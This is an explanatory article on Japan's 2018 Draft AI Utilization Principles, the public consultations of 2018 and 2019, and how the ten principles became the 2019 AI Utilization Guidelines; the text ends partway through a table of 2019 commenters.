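# Japan's Draft AI Utilization Principles and the Public Consultations of 2018 and 2019

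## What did the draft principles of July 2018 say, and to whom?

The Draft AI Utilization Principles are ten non-binding principles for people and firms that use artificial intelligence. The Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議), an expert body at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), published them on 17 July 2018. The Japanese text is part of the Conference's 2018 Report, *報告書２０１８* (2018), and a tentative English translation appeared as *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018). The Conference consulted the public once in 2018 and once in 2019, and in August 2019 the principles became the AI Utilization Guidelines, a longer text with a commentary on each principle.

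MIC is the ministry in charge of telecommunications. Its policy research institute set up the Conference in October 2016 to succeed a study group that had met earlier that year. According to the ministry's draft terms of reference, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）* (2016), Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired the Conference. Most members were professors, in fields including law, economics and engineering. Others were executives from firms such as NTT Data, Hitachi, Fujitsu and the Japanese arms of Microsoft and IBM.

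The Conference uses "AI networking" to mean connecting AI systems with each other and with other systems over the internet and similar networks. Its members focused on networking because a connected system can spread its effects, good or bad, immediately and across borders. They described AI networking as a four-stage process. In 2018 they believed the first stage was under way, in which individual AI systems go online but do not yet coordinate with one another.

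Their earlier work dealt with developers. At a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu in April 2016, Sanae Takaichi, then the minister, handed out eight principles for people who research and build AI. The ministry's one-page *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* covered transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The other ministers agreed to continue the discussion with help from the OECD. In July 2017 the Conference followed with its Draft AI R&D Guidelines, which the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) describes as explaining nine principles. The new principle, collaboration, concerns how systems connect.

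The Conference tested its drafts through a 意見募集 (*iken boshū*), or call for opinions. Officials post a draft, anyone may send written comments before a deadline, and the Conference publishes replies to the main ones. A 2005 revision of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (1993) created a similar statutory procedure, in Chapter VI, for draft cabinet orders and ministerial ordinances, as OIEA explains in *Japan's Public Comment System* (2023). A report by an expert body is not an order, so consulting on one appears to be voluntary, and voluntary consultations can be very short. In June 2026 the Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, complained in *人工知能基本計画（素案）に関する意見* (2026) that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on a national AI plan. The Conference allowed 24 days for the draft 2017 Report, according to the ministry's *意見募集要領* (2017), and 15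 days for the draft 2018 Report. The 2018 consultation ran from 12 to 26 June, so the July text reflects some of the comments.

### Why users needed a text of their own

Much of the case for a second text follows from the Conference's definition of AI. The Conference defines AI software as software that can change its own output or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge. Such a system may behave differently a year after delivery, and the difference may come from data that the developer never saw. Expectations for developers therefore leave a gap, and the people best placed to fill it are often those who supply the system's data, install its updates and decide how to use its output.

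At the first meeting, one member, Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, had asked the group to consider use alongside development, and another, Shuya Hayashi of Nagoya University, had wanted a framework for use as a second pillar next to the developer guidelines (minutes, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, 2016).

The Conference took this up after July 2017 by studying cases. Between January and April 2018 it heard from 17 businesses, public agencies and trade associations, whose names it kept confidential, and it wrote case studies of what could go wrong in fields such as driving, diagnosis and recruitment. In one, a self-driving car whose software has not been updated for a long time may misread an obstacle and crash. The manufacturer can issue an update, but somebody else may have to install it.

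The members identified nine types of problem from the cases. In the summary slides, the Conference's *報告書2018* (2018), they labeled each principle with the problem or problems it was meant to address.

### Who counts as a user

The word "user" covers a lot of ground in the draft. It takes in anyone who uses an AI system or an AI service, including firms that sell AI services to others. The Conference splits this population in two:

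- *AI service providers* supply AI services to others as a business, or supply updates and further training for AI systems.
- *End users* use AI without doing so. They are *business users* if they use it in the course of business and *consumer users* otherwise.

The draft does not count four other groups as users. Developers research and build AI systems. Data providers supply the data that other people's systems learn from. Indirect users receive services that end users provide with the help of AI. Third parties do not use the AI, but it affects their rights or interests.

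The Conference's loan example shows how the classes fit together. A developer builds a system that screens loan applications and sells it to a bank. Because the developer continues to supply updates and additional training after the sale, it is also an AI service provider, and the principles for users apply to it. If it had supplied nothing after delivery, only the 2017 draft for developers would concern it. The bank uses the system in its business but sells loans rather than an AI service, so it is an end user, specifically a business user. The applicant, who is granted or refused the loan, is an indirect user. Despite the name, indirect users do not count as users, and the 2018 Report mentions a suggestion to rename them for that reason. Several principles describe what the bank should do on the applicant's behalf, but none describe anything the applicant should do.

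Some of the roles differ for a self-driving taxi. The car maker is again both developer and AI service provider, because it keeps updating the cars. The taxi company uses the cars and sells rides in them. Since the ride is itself an AI service, the company is also an AI service provider, and the passenger is an end user. A pedestrian whom the taxi hits is a third party, because the pedestrian suffers damage despite having no dealings with the car, the company or the maker. The Conference also gives the example of a smart speaker at home, where family members and visiting friends are third parties because the device may affect their privacy.

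It is a little odd that a passenger in the back seat counts as a user with responsibilities, while a loan applicant, whose life the AI's judgment may affect far more, does not. This is because the Conference classifies people by their visible role, regardless of what they know or control. Some members were uneasy about this and wanted to distinguish people who know they are using AI from those who do not, and people who manage a system or can adjust its inputs and outputs from those who cannot. They also wanted special attention for children, the elderly and people with disabilities. The Conference recorded these opinions and left them for later.

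### The ten principles

| Principle | Addressees | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proper utilization | All users | Safety; division of roles |
| 2. Data quality | All users, data providers | Data; legitimacy and fairness |
| 3. Collaboration | AI service providers, business users, data providers; all users for the risks of networking | Collaboration |
| 4. Safety | All users | Safety |
| 5. Security | All users, data providers | Security |
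| 6. Privacy | All users, data providers | Privacy |
| 7. Human dignity and individual autonomy | All users | Legitimacy and fairness |
| 8. Fairness | AI service providers, business users, data providers | Legitimacy and fairness |
| 9. Transparency | AI service providers, business users | Black box |
| 10. Accountability | AI service providers, business users | Social acceptance |

Only the first seven of the ten principles apply to consumer users. The Conference uses mild verbs throughout, writing that users should "make efforts", "pay attention" or "take into consideration". It uses "respect" only for human dignity.

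The Conference also grouped the principles by whether they promote the benefits of AI, reduce its risks or foster trust, and some principles belong to more than one group. According to a footnote in the 2018 Report, proper utilization, data quality and collaboration increase benefits and reduce risks. Safety, security and privacy reduce risks. Dignity, fairness, transparency and accountability reduce risks and make people more willing to accept AI.

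Each principle is a sentence or two long and is followed by "points to discuss". These are tentative expectations, phrased in Japanese as questions (roughly, "might we not expect users to...?"). Many end with an open question about which cases the expectation covers and how far it goes. In July 2018 the points were still an agenda for discussion, and the Conference later turned them into guidance.

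**Proper utilization.** Users should make efforts to use AI in a proper scope and manner, with a proper division of roles between humans and AI and among the users themselves. The weightiest point is human intervention. Where it is necessary and possible, as in medical care, a human should decide whether and how to use the AI's judgment. But when is it necessary? The Conference lists four considerations:

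- the rights and interests of the people whom the judgment affects, and what those people want
- how reliable the AI's judgment is compared with a human's
- how much time a human would need to decide
- what abilities one can expect of the user

The draft does not rank these factors, and they can conflict. In a moving car, for example, the high stakes are a reason to have a human decide, but there is little time to do so. A related point concerns what users should watch for when a machine is due to hand control back to a person.

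Under this principle, each user should also take on the role and responsibility that fit their knowledge and how easily they can act. Providers and business users should weigh benefits against risks. The Conference includes the active use of AI to raise productivity in that weighing, so a user could fall short by being too cautious.

**Data quality.** The Japanese name of this principle is "proper learning" (適正学習). Users and data providers should pay attention to the quality of the data from which an AI system learns, such as its accuracy and completeness. If the system's judgments get worse, they may need to retrain it on better data. The main open question is how much attention to expect, from whom and in which cases. This matters because the principle covers every user, from a bank that can inspect the data when it retrains its screening model to a taxi passenger who cannot. The Conference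 concedes in the 2018 Report that it grouped the addressees together, and that what is expected of providers and end users would have to differ.

Under the principle of **collaboration**, AI service providers, business users and data providers should pay attention to how AI systems work together, and all users should bear in mind that networking can create or amplify risks. The draft lists six such risks: one system's fault may spread to the whole network, systems may fail to coordinate, their interactions may become too complex to verify, a few AIs may gain too much influence, pooled information may erode privacy, and systems may act in unexpected ways. In one of the Conference's scenarios, ambulances and hospitals share out resources after a disaster. If one hospital's AI system loses its connection, the allocation may break down, and emergency care may break down as a result. To support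 the benefits of collaboration, the Conference hopes for common data formats and protocols. According to a footnote, nobody has to connect, and each firm may decide whether to join or leave a network.

**Safety.** Users should take care that AI does not kill or injure people or damage their property "through the actuators or other devices". Actuators are the motors and similar parts that a machine uses to act on the physical world. The principle protects indirect users and third parties as well as the users themselves. It has one point for discussion, which covers inspecting, repairing and updating the system as necessary and working out in advance what to do if it causes harm. The wording suits the taxi and the pedestrian better than it suits a wrong diagnosis on a screen, although the Conference names medical care as one of the fields it has in mind.

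**Security.** Users and data providers should pay attention to the security of AI systems and services and take measures that are reasonable given the technology of the day. This leaves a consumer with less to do than a cloud company. The risk most specific to AI is that a system can become vulnerable by learning from inaccurate or inappropriate data. Service providers should also offer security services to end users and share information about incidents with them.

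Under the draft's privacy principle, users and data providers should take care that the use of AI does not infringe anyone's privacy, including their own. The stakes are highest in profiling. Providers and business users who profile people for recruitment, personnel evaluation or lending should give due consideration to those people's privacy. This applies to the bank in the loan example. The draft also warns consumers that someone who grows too attached to a pet robot may carelessly tell it confidential things about themselves and other people.

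Under the principle of **human dignity and individual autonomy**, all users should respect both. The difficult issue is AI that manipulates people's decisions or emotions, or that people come to depend on too much. In the English translation, users "may be expected to pay attention" to these risks, whereas in the Japanese version the Conference asks whether it is appropriate to expect this of users at all, and who should do what about the risks. The Japanese question is better, since people who are being manipulated have difficulty noticing it. For AI that links to the human brain or body, the Conference refers users to the existing debate in bioethics.

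**Fairness.** AI service providers, business users and data providers should take care that AI judgments do not unfairly discriminate against individuals. The points mention race, creed and gender, and identify two sources of unfairness, the data and the algorithm. A sample may misrepresent the population it comes from, or it may accurately reproduce a bias that society already has, and the Conference asks for attention to both problems. It also suggests human intervention as a safeguard, but again leaves open when and how much.

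**Transparency.** Providers and business users should pay attention to whether someone can verify an AI system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments. Verification requires records, and for self-driving cars the Conference suggests keeping enough for investigators to find the cause of an accident and prevent another. Explanation matters most in medicine, personnel decisions and lending, where a judgment can seriously affect a person's rights. The Conference adds that deep learning predicts accurately but is hard to explain, and does not resolve this conflict between accuracy and explainability.

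In a note to this principle, the Conference says that it does not intend to require disclosure of algorithms, source code or training data, and that anyone interpreting the principle should also consider privacy and trade secrets. So a bank could keep its records and give a rejected applicant reasons without disclosing the model. This protects the developer's business but leaves the applicant with few ways to check whether the reasons are the real ones.

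**Accountability.** Providers and business users should make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders, including consumer users and indirect users. The main practical measure is a usage policy, which a firm would publish or send to the people concerned. The policy would state that the firm uses AI, what it uses it for and how, what the risks are, and whom to contact with questions. This may be the most valuable item in the draft for the loan applicant, who would have little reason to ask for an explanation of a decision without knowing that AI was involved. The principle itself does not mention third parties such as the pedestrian, but the Conference includes them in the points below it.

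### Soft law for international discussion

The Conference describes the ten principles as soft law, meaning guidance that carries no legal obligation or penalty. Ordinary law, such as the rules on personal information, still applies to firms that use AI. The members regarded the development and use of AI as being in its infancy and feared that legislation at this stage would discourage both. They preferred to build consensus through shared good practice and voluntary guidance, and to revise the text as the technology changed. This approach depends on firms choosing to follow the principles.

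The Conference also wrote the principles for readers outside Japan. AI services cross borders through networks, as the ministry's Yukiko Tsuchiya had pointed out in *Towards AI Network Society* (2018), slides for a United Nations forum that March. The Conference hoped that the G7 and the OECD would take up the principles together with its text for developers. It had not yet decided whether the final version should be a guideline, like the 2017 draft, or a "meta-guideline", a basic text that each industry would consult when writing its own rules.

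## What did the public say in 2018, and what was changed?

The consultation closed on 26 June, and the Conference published the finished 2018 Report three weeks later. In between, it condensed the comments into 72 numbered items and answered each one. Its list of comments and replies contains no names or count of submissions, and there may have been far fewer commenters than items. Ten items follow the same formula, asking the Conference to delete a passage or reclassify it as a known risk of some wider class, such as information systems, supply chains or man-made objects. Four others ask it, in nearly identical words, to mark which passages are new and which repeat earlier reports.

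One identifiable commenter is the Japan Association of New Economy, whose submission, *「AIネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書 2018（案）」に対する意見* (2018), matches the third item. The submission does not discuss the principles. The association argued that Japanese managers do not understand the value of AI, whereas American firms pay new AI engineers 50 to 60 million yen because they see results. It also wanted researchers at national laboratories to get credit for joint work with companies, as in Singapore, and recommended techniques for training AI on small amounts of data. The Conference included all three points in its chapter on future tasks.

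Two drafts of the replies survive. In the earlier draft the Conference promised changes in response to 12 items, and in the later one it promised changes for 19. The later draft is the better guide, because its promised changes appear in the July report. On that basis the 72 items break down as follows:

- 19 led to an amendment
- 49 met with a refusal or an explanation of the existing text
- 4 were only noted, mostly expressions of support

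Some of the 19 amendments barely changed the text. For example, when a commenter called the section on education illogical and asked the Conference to delete it, the Conference kept the section and added "introduction of the discussion" to its heading. Only six of the 19 concern the principles or the points to discuss under them. The Conference changed the text around the ten principles, but the wording of the principles is the same in June and July.

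### Statutes or soft law

The most detailed call for binding law came from a commenter who thought other people worried too much about AI. This commenter feared that misunderstanding and ignorance would turn the public against AI, and opposed ad hoc soft law because firms cannot predict it and will therefore invest less. If the government had to regulate, the commenter wanted statutes with clear conditions, designed as industrial policy and consistent with the rules in other fields. Another commenter similarly asked for laws with definite penalties, aimed at technically clear harms to society, in place of vague principles and groundless fears.

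Other comments proposed limits on the influence of the soft law itself. One asked the Conference to state that its report would not affect regulation in any form, including official warnings and guidelines. Another asked for a promise that future revisions of the principles would not apply to systems that developers had already built.

The Conference answered both calls for statutes by arguing that it was too early to legislate. The June draft had said only that aiming for regulation would be inappropriate. After the consultation, the Conference added the fuller argument to the opening chapter of the 2018 Report, where it is the main defence of soft law. The Conference told the people worried about influence that the principles do not regulate Japanese businesses or restrain their activities.

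These replies answer the request for a statute better than the complaint about soft law. The commenter claimed that unpredictable guidance also discourages investment, and the Conference did not compare the two effects. It also hoped that firms would share and adopt the principles. If they do, the principles will affect what firms build and sell, so their predictability will matter. Still, a statute with clear conditions needs a precise definition of AI, which the same commenter complained the Conference did not have, and that is a fairly good reason for not legislating in 2018.

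One commenter suggested a middle course for the development principles. Because developers might ignore the principles, the commenter said, the Conference should consider objective evaluations of AI, modelled on security audits, with lighter checks for hobby projects and other systems that cannot affect life or property. At first the Conference said only that it would bear this in mind. In July it added a note raising the possibility of separate treatment for AI that could seriously endanger people or that performs an important social function. The note contains no commitments, but it raises the idea of matching scrutiny to risk.

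### Requests to delete the principles

In twelve items, commenters asked the Conference to delete one or more principles. Together, these requests covered the first eight of the ten principles. Nobody asked it to delete the other two, transparency and accountability, outright. The list gives no reason for six of the twelve requests.

Commenters often argued that the risks are not specific to AI, because hackers attack all kinds of information systems and any man-made object can hurt someone. One commenter wrote that existing security standards already deal with such problems, so a report about AI should not cover them.

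The Conference's first answer, in the earlier draft of the replies, was the rather technical one that it had not described the safety, security and privacy principles as risks. It later replaced this with a better argument, that using AI may change the scope or size of the harm or call for different countermeasures. In the July report it added that AI will usually reach people as part of an ordinary information system, so it would study the risks of the two together.

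This is more convincing for some principles than for others. The security principle covers bad training data, a danger specific to systems that learn, but the inspections and repairs expected under the safety principle are sensible for almost any machine.

The Conference did add a footnote in response to the commenter who pointed to existing standards. It noted that its 2017 draft already directs developers to the OECD's security guidelines, and that a possible point for discussion was whether users should follow such guidelines too. It added a similar note about the OECD's privacy guidelines.

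The other main argument was that the principles were too demanding for users. One commenter called it unacceptable to make users judge whether their use of AI is proper, and said any duties should come from a new statute and differ by type of user. Another made the same complaint about data quality, and wanted separate standards for different users and kinds of data, or for the different purposes of the trained system.

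The Conference kept both principles, partly because they also discourage deliberate misuse, such as training a system on data known to be improper. It denied that it was asking too much and amended the text to make this clearer. In July it added to the general explanation of the principles the idea that a user's role depends on knowledge, ability and how easily the user can act. In June this idea had appeared as a point under proper utilization. Even users in the same class may have different roles and degrees of responsibility, but all of them should cooperate as far as they can to prevent and deal with accidents.

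This was probably the most useful change of 2018 for ordinary people, because the data quality principle can now hardly be read as requiring a taxi passenger to check the car's training data. But the commenter had asked for standards, and the Conference provided a general rule without saying what it requires of anyone in particular.

The objection to the **collaboration** principle was about competition. A commenter argued that open connections between systems are already the norm in business, and that a firm should be free to set itself apart by keeping its system closed. What firms should look after is the ability to disconnect. In response, the Conference made two additions:

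- The footnote that lets each firm join or leave a network is new in July, and it names the cost of building and running the system as a factor to consider.
- The point on interoperability now asks network service providers to pay attention to it "in light of the characteristics and use" of the AI.

The freedom to leave a network is not quite what the commenter wanted, because a firm may be free to disconnect and still have a system that stops working when it does. The Conference did not add an expectation that firms build systems that can be separated. It also declined to move the risks of networking to the safety principle. That principle covers harm through actuators, and problems can spread through a network without them. In response to a separate comment about common data formats and protocols, the Conference added a note that international specifications matter and that not everything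 needs a standard.

Three items proposed placing certain principles above the others, namely proper utilization, safety, and transparency together with accountability. The Conference said that all ten principles were important and that it had not ranked them. This was a missed opportunity, because principles can conflict, and users then need to know which matters more. The Conference did plan to look at how the principles relate to one another before it wrote the final text.

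A few commenters disagreed with the human-centred approach itself. One thought that dignity and autonomy are matters between humans and have nothing to do with AI. Another saw no problem if the ethics of AI become uncontrollable, since humans are worse at learning ethics anyway. A third wanted the Conference to stop describing humans as in charge and to assume that people cannot evaluate a machine's judgments. The Conference replied to the last two that people should be at the centre of society and should master AI, and that the G7 was also discussing "human-centred AI". This reply restates the goal without addressing whether people can evaluate an AI's judgments, a factual question that matters a great deal for the human intervention the draft recommends in medicine and elsewhere.

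### Is a black box a risk?

In this debate, a black box is an AI system whose judgments nobody can explain. One commenter argued that black boxes are not a risk, that calling them one could interfere with decisions based on large amounts of data, and that the Conference should not demand transparency from developers or users. Another compared black boxes to trade secrets, a widely recognized right, and said that if a dominant firm was too opaque, the government could pass a new law or use the Antimonopoly Act, Japan's competition statute.

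The Conference answered this comparison well by pointing out that the owner of a trade secret knows what the secret is, whereas even the people who manage a deep learning system may not understand why it produced a result. A firm that can disclose a trade secret to a court or an accident investigator still can't give them a reason it doesn't know. The Conference added that the cause of an accident is hard to find if nobody can verify what an AI system decided.

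It was less convincing when it tried to reassure the commenters that the transparency principle, in both the text for developers and the new one for users, applies only within a reasonable scope given the technology and its use. The principle for users does not contain this limit in either the June or the July text, and the points below it leave open how far the expectation should go.

In the earlier draft of the replies, the Conference said that it had listed the black box as an issue (課題), not a risk, but it dropped this sentence from the later draft. The distinction would have been hard to defend, because the introductions to both the June draft and the July report give black-box judgments as an example of AI's risks.

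The Conference did revise one phrase. In the June draft, it had warned that networking might turn the system as a whole into a black box. A commenter asked it to delete this or to say that the whole may become a complex system that is difficult to analyse. In July the Conference wrote that the interactions between systems may become complex and difficult to analyse. The new wording is an improvement because it identifies a cause of the difficulty, which could arise from the interactions even if each system were easy enough to understand alone. The term "black box" remained elsewhere in the report, including as the type of problem that the transparency principle addresses.

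### Definitions, disclosure and accountability

Several items concern definitions. Three are requests to define AI networking and the "Wisdom Network Society" (智連社会) with the precision of requirements engineering, the discipline of specifying exactly what a system must do. The Wisdom Network Society is the Conference's ideal of a society in which people use networked AI to pool their wisdom. The Conference refused the requests, saying in one reply that basic ideals do not need such precision. Another commenter complained that the Conference had called in 2017 for more work on its definitions and had made no progress since.

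In response, the Conference reprinted the definitions from the 2017 report in a footnote, without making them more precise, and repeated that the discussion should continue. The footnote explains that the definitions mainly concern the specialized AI already in use, but can include general AI if it changes its outputs or program by learning.

Commenters disagreed about disclosure. One found the transparency principle inadequate and wanted to add a principle of disclosure. The Conference replied that the transparency principle already covered verification, and that publishing data such as a system's inputs and outputs would need careful thought because of privacy and trade secrets. Another commenter supported the existing note against mandatory disclosure of algorithms, source code and training data, and the Conference kept it. People who want to see their own personal data would have to rely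 on the data protection rules. Those rules may help a rejected loan applicant find out what the bank knows about them, but they won't necessarily help the applicant find out how the model used that information.

The Conference revised a related note on data portability, people's ability to download the data an organization has collected about them and pass it to another. In June it considered easy portability desirable. In July it considered portability desirable in some cases and wanted to weigh factors such as costs and the state of competition. None of the 72 items mentions portability, so this change probably came from the Conference's own discussions.

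Finally, a commenter asked for a definition of accountability. The Conference refused, saying it used the word in its ordinary sense of 説明責任 (*setsumei sekinin*), a duty to explain. This is narrower than the usual English meaning, which often includes answering for the consequences, for example by correcting a mistake or compensating the victim. Under the narrower meaning, a bank could be accountable by telling applicants how it uses AI and what the risks are, even if it never corrected a wrong decision. The Conference did not define the term until 2019.

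## How did ten principles become guidelines by June 2019?

In October 2018 the Conference set up a study group on AI governance, chaired by Susumu Hirano of Chuo University, to turn the draft principles into practical guidance. The group heard from experts on each principle and had met eight times by May 2019. Drafts of the Guidelines survive from April and May, and the consultation ran from 15 June to 2 July, according to the published submissions.

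The exact text posted on 15 June has not been found, so the comparison below uses the May draft of the Guidelines. The two are probably very close, because one commenter in the ministry's replies to the comments, *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* (2019), discusses numbered examples such as the self-driving taxi. These examples appear in the May version of the draft report that accompanied the Guidelines, the Conference's *報告書 2019（案）* (2019), but not in the April version.

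### What each draft added

The April draft of the Guidelines already had most of the new structure. The Conference kept all ten principles and replaced the 2018 questions with separate expectations for businesses and consumers.

In May the Conference made several larger changes:

- It added a rule that lets users select the principles relevant to them.
- It addressed accountability to all users.
- It stated in the preface that the Guidelines are non-binding and do not aim at regulation.
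- It labeled the guidance for consumers "for reference" and mostly called it desirable, where in April it had mostly been expected.

In April the Conference had explained that engineers can build a criterion of fairness into an algorithm once somebody has chosen one, so the rules for choosing it matter a great deal. The main text of the May draft kept only a note that fairness has several definitions and criteria. This is a pity, because people who agree that a bank should lend fairly may still disagree about what fairness requires.

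### How the Guidelines are organized

The Guidelines are meant to promote the use of AI. The Conference reasons that if users increase the benefits of AI and limit its risks, people will trust it more and adoption will follow. In May it added that Japan should speed up to avoid falling behind other countries.

Seven basic philosophies come next:

- a human-centred society that respects dignity and autonomy
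- respect for diversity and inclusion
- a sustainable society
- a proper balance of benefits and risks
- roles that match each user's abilities and knowledge
- international sharing of soft law and good practice
- constant review of the Guidelines

In 2018, the balance of benefits and risks and the matching of roles to abilities were points under the principle of proper utilization. They are now basic philosophies that apply to all ten principles.

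The Guidelines keep the 2017 definition of AI, but in May the Conference moved it from the end of the text to the front. They cover only AI systems that can connect to a network, however much harm other systems could do locally.

The guidelines begin with the definition, purpose and philosophies, followed by the classes of users, the ten principles, the typical stages of using AI, a commentary and a table of when each point matters. The commentary divides the principles into 27 points, and an annex gives examples of measures. The document combines elements of the guideline and the "meta-guideline" considered in 2018. It gives guidance common to all fields, and the Conference hopes people in each field will refer to it when considering whether their field needs its own rules.

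### Who counts as a user, and when the principles matter

The study group nearly changed the definitions of business users and consumer users. Some members pointed out that a firm that only buys an AI service has little in common with one that trains and runs its own AI, and resembles a consumer. Others objected that a business acts repeatedly in a professional role and should not count as a consumer. According to the May report, the Conference kept the 2018 definitions and added notes. A business that only uses AI may be unable to take as much care as others, but it should ask the developer or provider to act. A consumer who operates an AI system may have to take as much care as a provider.

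The Conference dropped the class of indirect users, explaining that it saw no need to set out separate expectations for them. Loan applicants and patients are now third parties, like the pedestrian whom the taxi hits. The reason is fair, but the class had also identified people to whom others had responsibilities. In April the Conference still defined third parties as people whom AI affects "incidentally" (付随的に), a word that hardly fits someone whose loan the AI refuses, and it deleted the word in May. Loan applicants seem to lose little from the change, because the commentary asks businesses to explain their AI to third parties and respect their privacy.

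The Conference also described two patterns of use. People who operate AI themselves, which includes training it, go through five phases:

1. **Planning:** they set the purpose and decide roughly which data to use.
2. **Building:** they collect and prepare data, train a model and test it.
3. **Implementation:** they install the model in a system and check how it works with other systems.
4. **Deployment:** they make it available and inform the people who will use it.
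5. **Operation:** they monitor the AI as it changes and answer inquiries.

People who only use AI go through two stages. Before use, they read the information from the developer or provider. During use, they follow that information and install any necessary updates. A bank that only buys screening as a service follows this pattern, while one that retrains its own screening model follows the first pattern.

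The table at the end matches the 27 points to these phases. For businesses that operate AI, data quality matters in the building phase, and keeping logs matters from implementation onward. For consumers, data quality matters only if they collect data themselves, so the taxi passenger no longer has to think about it.

The table has no column for planning, although that is when a firm decides what to use AI for. For businesses, it also lists attention to biased data and algorithms only in the building phase. Since AI can change after delivery, a bank should also watch for bias while the system is running. Each round of retraining could count as a new building phase, but the table does not specify this.

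### Choosing among the ten principles

Under the rule of selection, not every use of AI calls for all ten principles. Users first pick the relevant ones based on the purpose and social context, then consult the commentary and decide which measures to take and how far to go. The Conference expects users to do this voluntarily.

The rule partly answers the 2018 complaint that the principles demanded too much. For example, a shop with a simple recommendation system can skip most of the guidance on physical safety that a maker of self-driving cars would need. The rule also lets users set their own priorities, which the Conference had declined to do for them.

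Whoever selects the principles may benefit from leaving one out. A bank could decide that fairness matters little for its loans, and the rule does not require it to record or justify that decision. The Conference also sets no minimum for high-stakes uses. Because the Guidelines are voluntary, a bank could ignore fairness even without the rule, but the rule makes it easier to do so while claiming to follow the Guidelines. A partial remedy may come later, since the Conference wanted to study self-assessment and outside review, and to use concrete cases to discuss which principles call for which measures.

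The commentary leaves similar choices to users. The Conference addressed the open question of how much attention to pay to data quality by saying that businesses should set a standard of accuracy in advance and retrain the AI if it falls below that standard. They should consider the scale and frequency of possible harm to people's rights, the state of the technology and the cost of maintaining accuracy. This is more useful than the 2018 text, but each business still chooses its own standard.

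### What changed in the principles

Seven of the ten principles are essentially the same as in the 2018 text. The changes are in the other three:

| Principle | July 2018 | May 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protects users, indirect users and third parties | Protects "users and others" and third parties |
| Fairness | Take care that AI does not unfairly discriminate against individuals | Also bear in mind that AI judgments may contain bias |
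| Accountability | AI service providers and business users, toward stakeholders including consumer users and indirect users | All users, toward stakeholders |

The change to safety follows from the new classes. The clause on bias, which was already in the April draft, is a modest improvement because under it businesses should look for a cause of discrimination as well as avoid the result.

In April the accountability principle still applied only to providers and business users. The April slides named indirect users as people to whom these groups were accountable, although the chart of users in the same slides had already dropped that class. In May it became a principle for all users, and the Conference gave no reason when it presented the new wording. The practical effect is small, since the commentary only calls it desirable for consumers to do what their knowledge and abilities allow and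 to contact the business if they doubt a result.

The new definition of accountability, which goes beyond the 2018 duty to explain, matters more. The Conference defined the term as taking measures such as explaining the legitimate reasons for a judgment and, where necessary, paying compensation, so that the people affected understand. Under this definition, a bank that wrongly refused a loan might owe the applicant compensation as well as an explanation.

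A footnote in the draft report suggests that people who do not use AI when society expects them to may one day have to explain why.

The Conference also moved profiling from the privacy principle to the principle of dignity and autonomy. In 2018 it had referred to "privacy, etc.", but it now asks businesses to consider any disadvantage to the person profiled. The change suits a loan applicant, for whom a refusal may be worse than any loss of privacy.

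### Human intervention, from question to guidance

In 2018 the Conference had left open when a human should decide whether to use an AI's judgment, and had offered only four sample criteria. In April 2019 it answered that providers and business users should decide whether a human needs to intervene according to the field and purpose. It also raised a problem that the 2018 points had left out: the person with the final say may not realistically be able to disagree with the AI. By May the guidance amounted to the following procedure:

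1. Decide whether human intervention is necessary and possible, with the help of example criteria in the annex.
2. If a human has the final say, specify in advance what that person should judge, on the basis of explanations from an AI that can explain itself.
3. Consider checking the AI as well, by using a second AI or by slightly altering the inputs to see how it behaves.
4. If control may pass from a machine to a person, settle who is responsible before, during and after the handover. The provider should explain the handover to end users in advance and train them where necessary.

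In medicine, part of the first step is already settled. According to the draft report, the health ministry announced in December 2018 that a doctor who uses AI still makes the diagnosis and bears final responsibility for it. The Guidelines therefore add most at the second step. A hospital could specify which findings the doctor must check independently, so that the doctor does more than approve the AI's answer. A bank, by contrast, has to decide for itself whether a loan officer should review refusals.

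The second step assumes that the AI can explain its judgments, which is difficult with deep learning. When the explanation is poor, the third step may help catch errors, but it won't give the doctor a reason to agree or disagree with the AI.

Whether a human really decides also affects what the loan applicant learns. Under the accountability principle, businesses should publish a usage policy if their AI directly affects consumers or third parties. A footnote says that they do not necessarily have to if the AI only drafts a decision and a human genuinely (実質的に) makes it. The main text gives no test for "genuinely", so a bank could keep quiet about its AI because a loan officer signs every refusal, even if the officer almost never disagrees with the AI.

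In another footnote, the Conference mentioned that Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to final decisions made by automated processing alone. The Conference did not propose such a right for Japan. The guidance on human intervention is the same in the final text of August 2019, so the public almost certainly saw it in this form in June.

### The Social Principles and the OECD

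A government council adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI on 29 March 2019. The seven principles are addressed mainly to legislators and government agencies and are based on three philosophies: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability.

The first three basic philosophies of the Guidelines match these three closely. In the April report the Conference had already mapped all seven of its philosophies onto the Social Principles and found that they broadly agreed. The mapping shows that the Conference checked for consistency, but it does not prove that the Conference borrowed from the Social Principles. The Cabinet Office had also drawn on the Conference's 2017 and 2018 texts for the Social Principles. The Conference left out fair competition and innovation, which it considered matters for society rather than for an individual user.

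The Social Principles affected the role of the Guidelines by calling on developers and businesses to adopt and follow their own AI principles. The Conference presented the Guidelines as a reference for writing those principles. This role fits the rule of selection, because a firm writing its own principles has to choose what to include.

On 22 May 2019, the OECD adopted its Recommendation on AI, which contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. Hirano and the Conference's chair, Osamu Sudoh, belonged to the expert group that drafted it, and the study group held a workshop with OECD officials in Tokyo that February. The Conference concluded that Japan had contributed greatly and that the Recommendation was therefore consistent with the Japanese texts. This is Japan's own account of its influence, but Hirano and Sudoh's membership in the expert group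 makes some influence likely.

The OECD text had a less visible effect on the Guidelines. In May the Conference added the Recommendation to its comparison of AI guidelines, and noted that readers who want to put the OECD principles into practice can use the matching parts of the commentary. It also described the Recommendation as applying to everyone involved with AI. That might explain why accountability became a principle for all users in the same month, though the Conference did not say so. The OECD planned to discuss practical measures in July and November 2019, and the Conference said it wanted to present its commentary there as a basis for international agreement.

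## What did commenters win in 2019, and what became of the text?

The consultation of June and July 2019 drew 15 submissions, seven from organisations and eight from individuals. The ministry published them in full, with the organisations' names.

| Organisation | Comments | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, through its AI task force | 4 | A new title, a minimum set of principles, firmer language on fairness |
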